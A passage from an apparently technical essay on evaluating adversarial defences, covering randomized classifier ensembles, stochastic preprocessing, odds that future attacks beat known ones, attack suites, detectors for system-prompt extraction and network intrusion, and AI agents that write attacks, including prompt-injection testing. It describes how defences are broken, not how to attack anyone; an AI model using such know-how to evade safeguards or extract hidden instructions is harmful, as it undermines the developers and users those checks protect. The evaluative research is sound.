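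The joint attacks in Mahmood and colleagues' lists also blend gradients, so they may partly share the weakness of the usual attack, although they adjust the blend during the search. Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 list includes ARC.

### When a random choice helps at all

Researchers have since studied theoretically when mixing is worthwhile, because a random ensemble can do worse than its best member. For two deterministic classifiers, one can find this condition by sorting the pictures.

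Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which some permitted alteration fools the first and the second classifier, with η₁ no larger than η₂. Let S be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same alteration. If the defender uses the first classifier with probability p, and p is at least ½, the worst-case error is

η₁ + (1 − p)(η₂ − η₁ − S).

On the pictures in S, the attacker has to pick a target and picks the more likely one, so the defender is right with probability 1 − p. Mixing lowers the error only if S is larger than η₂ − η₁, the gap between the two classifiers, and the error is then lowest at p = ½. If S is smaller, the defender should use the better classifier alone.

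Intermediate weights such as 0.698 or 0.9 are therefore never the only best choice against an attacker who can search the whole perturbation set. They can be best against a list of alterations, because a list leaves some out. The formula also shows why joint attacks matter so much. When an attacker finds an alteration of a picture that fools both members, the defender can no longer count that picture in S.

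### Random changes to the picture itself

Some defences randomise the input instead of the choice of classifier. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues retested five of these in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Earlier researchers had broken them by averaging the gradient over 10 to 1,000 random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues removed the averaging, changed the step size and the number of steps, and still fooled the defences on 96.1% to 100% of images. They broke one defence with 200 gradient computations, while the original attack had used 30,000. An ordinary attack that takes many small steps uses a new random draw at each one, so the randomness averages out over the whole attack.

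The result makes a good score under a short attack harder to interpret, because the same method may break the defence when run for longer with a different step size.

More randomness makes the search harder, but Gao and colleagues prove in a simple model that a defender who recovers the lost clean accuracy loses the added robustness. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 or −1, depending on its class, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defence adds random noise that raises the input by 1 on average. The defender can then retrain, which moves the boundary to match the shift, and take a majority vote over many noisy copies. The table gives the results for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

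| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, of those correct before | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the third column, and by that measure the noise helps until the vote removes its effect. As a share of all inputs, however, accuracy under attack is lower with the noise than without it. The noise appears to help because it causes many inputs near the boundary to be misclassified before the attack, and the measure excludes those inputs. This toy model, with one number per input, doesn't show that every random transformation is useless on real pictures, but it does show why researchers should report a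 defence's accuracy over all pictures, including those it gets wrong before any attack.

### What solving the program again can repair

Supporters of tuned ensembles can accept all of these results and still argue that the list of attacks used in tuning is easy to extend. Solving the program again takes only minutes once every defence has labelled the new pictures. Making the altered pictures takes more computation, since an attack such as MIME needs many gradient computations per picture, and someone has to think of the attack first.

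Diversity still helps after the joint attacks are added to the list. With all 28 attacks included, the best random choice among the seven defences in Mahmood and colleagues' matrix keeps 57.3% accuracy, seven points more than RF alone, and letting groups of defences vote adds about five more points. The failures under ARC involve random choice and don't directly apply to ensembles that vote or average.

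Another option is to change the members. Deng and Mu note that individual members of an averaging ensemble can still be fooled on some inputs, so they train each member further on pictures altered to fool the whole ensemble. They report that adding this step improved four existing ensemble defences. It takes more computation than reweighting the members, but it can remove shared weaknesses that reweighting can only work around.

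In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Luo et al. (2026) study classifiers that return a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They prove that their mixture maintains this probability against the best attacker within a defined attack space, even if the attacker's behaviour changes over time. They explicitly limit the guarantee to attacks within that space.

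For a known list of attacks, solving for the weights again gives the best mix of the available defences, but it can't improve the defences themselves. Under S(RF,VF), the most accurate of the seven defences keeps 63% accuracy, so choosing among them at random can't do better, however often the defender updates the weights.

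## Whether results on known attacks extend to future ones

A defender can solve the linear program again once a new attack appears, but until then the ensemble must rely on weights tuned on older attacks. An r* computed from 28 attacks is evidence about a 29th only if something connects the 29th to the rest. Exchangeability, the assumption that known and future attacks were equally likely to have appeared in any order, would provide that connection.

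### The odds if attacks came in random order

Take a defence that someone has already fixed, and call one attack stronger than another if it leaves the defence with lower accuracy. Suppose there are K known attacks and m future ones, with no ties. If they are exchangeable, the strongest of all K + m is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is one of the future attacks, so that at least one of them beats every known attack, is therefore

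m / (K + m).

For a single new attack, this is 1/(K + 1).

| Known attacks (K) | Next attack is stronger than all of them | At least one of the next 28 is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 84.8% |
| 28 | 3.4% | 50% |
| 64 | 1.5% | 30.4% |

The result needs no information about how the attacks work. But it gives only the chance of a new low in accuracy, not the size of the drop, which could be from 57% to 56% or from 57% to zero.

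Tuning makes the odds worse because the program picks weights to suit the known attacks. Suppose the 28 attacks in the 2022 payoff matrix of Mahmood and colleagues had come in random order, and the defender had tuned on the first 27. The last attack would push accuracy below r* only if leaving it out had raised r*. This is true of four of the 28 attacks, so the chance would be 4/28, or 14%. The chance for a defence fixed in advance would be 1/28, or 3.6%.

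The number of attacks that matter in this way can't exceed the number of defences in the program. With seven defences tuned on 28 exchangeable attacks, the chance that the next attack breaks r* is therefore at most 7/29, or about 24%.

### Why the order is not random

The 64 attacks on the 2025 list come from a handful of methods, each aimed at different defences or pairs of defences. An attack that reuses one of these methods is unlikely to differ much from those already listed. For a new method, the relevant K is closer to the number of methods than to the number of attacks. If there are five methods, the chance that the next one beats the strongest version of each is 1/6, or 17%, instead of 1.5%.

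Assuming that attacks come in random order can also be too pessimistic. The mixture of RF and VF was tuned on two of the 28 attacks. Under this assumption, each of the other 26 would have had at least a one-in-three chance of pushing the mixture below its r*, so we would expect about nine or more to do so. Only the joint attack on RF and VF did. The two tuning attacks targeted the mixture's own members, so they were much more damaging than a random pair from the list.

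Real attackers look for whatever works. Suppose an attacker tries 28 candidates, exchangeable with the 28 attacks on the list, and keeps the best one. The chance that it is stronger than every attack on the list is 50%, and with 280 candidates the chance is 91%. In practice the attacker should do better still by designing candidates against the finished ensemble.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Accuracy under the attacks known at publication has therefore often been a poor guide to accuracy under later ones. The count does not give a failure rate, because researchers choose which defences to re-examine.

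### How much known attacks overlap

If most attacks succeed on the same images, a long list of attacks tests a defence little more thoroughly than a short one. Two projects that automatically build attack suites offer some evidence on this.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, a program that builds a suite of attacks from a pool. In each round, it adds the attack and step count that fool the network on the most additional pictures per step. Within a total of 1,000 steps, the finished suites contained four of the five available attacks for L∞ changes and three of the six for L2 changes.

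The method relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never adds more to a larger suite than to a smaller one contained in it. In the earlier example with ten pictures, attack A worked on pictures 1 to 4 and attack B on pictures 4 to 7, so B alone fools the ensemble on four pictures but adds only three once A is in the suite. From this property, Liu and colleagues prove that their suite reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same pool and number of steps.

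Diminishing returns apply to a given attack as the suite grows, but the next attack someone invents won't necessarily add less than the last one did. In the same example, attack C worked on picture 8, where both A and B failed, so it would have added that picture to a suite of any size built from those two.

Liu and colleagues built their suites on two older CIFAR-10 networks, which ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench lists, and then ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases they found a lower accuracy than anyone had reported. The drop was less than a tenth of a percentage point in 22 of those cases, and the largest was 3.28 points.

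Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used a similar procedure with attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each picture. They chose suites of these attacks on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. They scored each suite by how close it came to the result of running the entire pool of attacks at full length. On average, the suites' scores on the new networks were within 0.4 percentage points of their scores on the old ones.

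Scionis and colleagues' largest suites use three attack algorithms for each way of measuring change. For L2 changes, they had six attacks to choose from and left out three that added too little. For L∞ changes, only three were available, and the suite uses them all. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running them longer rarely found a smaller harmful change. They conclude that giving every attack an equal share wastes queries on weak or redundant ones.

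The best attack suites also give similar results. At the usual L∞ limits, the 13 new networks were on average 0.2 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under the largest new suite. For L2 changes, accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower under the new suite.

The attacks may agree because they have found nearly every harmful alteration, or because they all follow the same gradients. The first explanation may be roughly right for ordinary adversarially trained networks, and it fits the certified network on which AutoAttack missed fewer than 1% of images. But every attack in the pool of Scionis and colleagues is a white-box gradient attack, and they say their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that AutoAE may do badly if the candidate attacks are too similar.

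Both projects held out defences, so their results show that known attacks keep working on newer networks. Neither tested whether an ensemble that has already been tuned withstands a new attack, which is the problem its defender faces.

### Leaving out whole families

A family is a group of attacks that share a method or a goal. Leaving out a whole family is a harder test than leaving out one variant, because no closely related attack stays in the training data. Two studies from late 2026 ran this harder test on detectors outside image classification and got opposite results.

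*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a language model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model. The researchers trained the detector on three of four published attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth, using about 8,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases, half of them harmless. It caught 99.9% of the attacks from one family and 100% from each of the other three, a mean recall of 99.98%, with no false alarms.

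In November, Zaro (2026) ran the same kind of test on network intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. The data were a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of network traffic, with about 1.7 million distinct connections after cleaning. Each connection has 82 numerical features, such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro used six families of attack and set every detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless connections.

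Zaro also altered the known attacks slightly to help them evade detection, changing only the 42 numbers that an attacker can influence. At most, the changes roughly doubled a typical number. The table gives the lowest detection rate under any of these alterations, next to the average for families left out of training. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered | Left-out families |
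|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost are also ensembles, since both combine many decision trees. For these two, Zaro also ran an exact search, which can prove that no permitted alteration of an attack evades the detector. The search proved this for 100.0% (rounded) of the attacks tested on XGBoost, yet XGBoost missed most attacks from left-out families, which were not among the alterations the proofs covered.

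Robustness was also a poor guide for choosing a detector. The two tree ensembles were equally robust, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks from left-out families. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the left-out families only to check that the substitute worked.

A second traffic dataset showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps for the tree ensembles. The random forest caught 83.3% of attacks from left-out families, XGBoost 71.0%, and the convolutional network 28.5%.

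### Why the two studies disagree

Similarity between families probably explains much of the difference. All four prompt-leakage families have the same goal and work by sending queries to a language model. The network attacks have little in common. Some flood a server with traffic, while others guess passwords or scan for open ports.

Zaro's results for single families support this explanation, up to a point.

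| Left-out family | Random forest | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS (flooding from many machines) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DoS (other attacks that overload a server) | 98.8% | 3.8% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 17.6% |
| Attacks on websites | 58.8% | 6.2% |

Every detector caught all the DDoS attacks, plausibly because they resemble the DoS attacks still in the training data. Without DDoS, the FT-Transformer's average detection rate would fall from 22.8% to about 7%. But the resemblance helped the neural networks in only one direction. The FT-Transformer missed 96% of the attacks when it was trained on DDoS and tested on DoS. A tester therefore can't tell from similarity alone whether a detector trained on one attack family will catch another.

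Chance also affects the results. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of the left-out botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, although the runs differed only in the random choice of training data and starting weights. The botnet and website tests had only 221 and 32 attacks per run, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families.

The choice of data may have made the prompt-leakage test too easy. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into a stream of ordinary queries, without leaving out any family, recall ranged from 91% to 100% and the false-positive rate reached 3.4%. Unfamiliar attacks should be harder to detect than familiar ones, so the near-perfect score on left-out families suggests that the prepared test cases were easier than a live stream.

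False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. In one test with attacks mixed into real conversations, the detector caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless queries. At those rates, if one query in ten is an attack, nearly a quarter of the detector's alarms are false. The left-out-family test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, so its results don't show this problem.

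The false-positive rate explains some of Zaro's low figures, but not the contrast between the studies. XGBoost ranked a random attack from a left-out family above a random harmless connection about 97% of the time, averaged over families. It still caught only 40.2% of these attacks, because many scored below the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless traffic. A looser threshold would have caught more. But Nayan and colleagues observed no false alarms, so their detector's higher recall did not come from raising more of them.

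Both studies cover few attack families. If the detector were fixed in advance and the prompt-leakage families were exchangeable, a fifth family would have a 20% chance of being harder to detect than the other four.

The comparison with image classifiers is loose. A new attack on an image ensemble usually searches the same perturbation set as the old ones, while password guessing and traffic flooding are different kinds of attack. Zaro's left-out families are closer to image attacks that go outside the perturbation set, such as rotations when the defender has prepared only for small changes to pixels. His results are a reason to expect large losses against such attacks. The failures under adaptive attacks are better evidence about new searches within the set.

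### When AI agents write the attacks

Until recently, the number of new attacks depended on how many researchers had time to write them. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language-model agents can write them. Its first version, from March 2025, has 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy while keeping changes to the images within the usual limits.

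| Agents | Published defences | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents together, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The July figures come from the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The best single agent's success rate on published defences had risen by nine percentage points in about four months. The models tested are now well over a year old, so current agents can probably break more of these defences.

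The success rate can't reach 100%, however good the agents become, because some defences keep more than half of their clean accuracy under attack. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench have done so under every attack anyone has tried. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a success on the benchmark is not a definitive break of the defence, since they may have run a simplified version or chosen poor settings. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so a model could have seen them in training, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't help it much.

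They also had to avoid filling the benchmark with near-copies of the same defence. Dozens of defences are variants of adversarial training that are trained differently but would be attacked in the same way, so an attack on one would very likely work on the others. Defences overlap as much as attacks do, and one new attack can lower the accuracy of many defences at once.

Later work has moved mainly to language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attacks that outperform all of the more than 30 existing methods in its comparison. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that testing with a fixed list of attacks often overestimates how well defences work against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one agent, automatically generated attacks raised the success rate against four of the five defences that had held up against the fixed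 list. However, *APEX* (2026) finds that the same generator added little to the original attacks in another setting.

Cheap attack design increases m, the number of new attacks a defence will face. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 on average, depending on the model, so 280 attempts would have cost roughly $140 to $1,050. By the earlier formula, they would have a 91% chance of including an attack stronger than all 28 on a list, even if the agent's attacks were no better on average than the listed ones.

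Defenders can use the same agents, which could make exchangeability more realistic than it is for a list of published attacks. Suppose a defender finishes tuning an ensemble and then has an agent attack it 99 times, each time from scratch. If an attacker later runs the same agent on the same ensemble with the same information and budget, the attacker's run is exchangeable with the defender's 99. The chance that it does more damage than all of them is then at most 1%. An attacker who also makes 99 runs has up to a 50% chance that at least one does more damage than all of the defender's.

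The argument holds only while the ensemble is unchanged. The defender has to restart the count with fresh runs after retuning the ensemble on the 99 attacks, or when attackers get a better agent, because the defender's old runs are then no longer exchangeable with the attackers' new ones.
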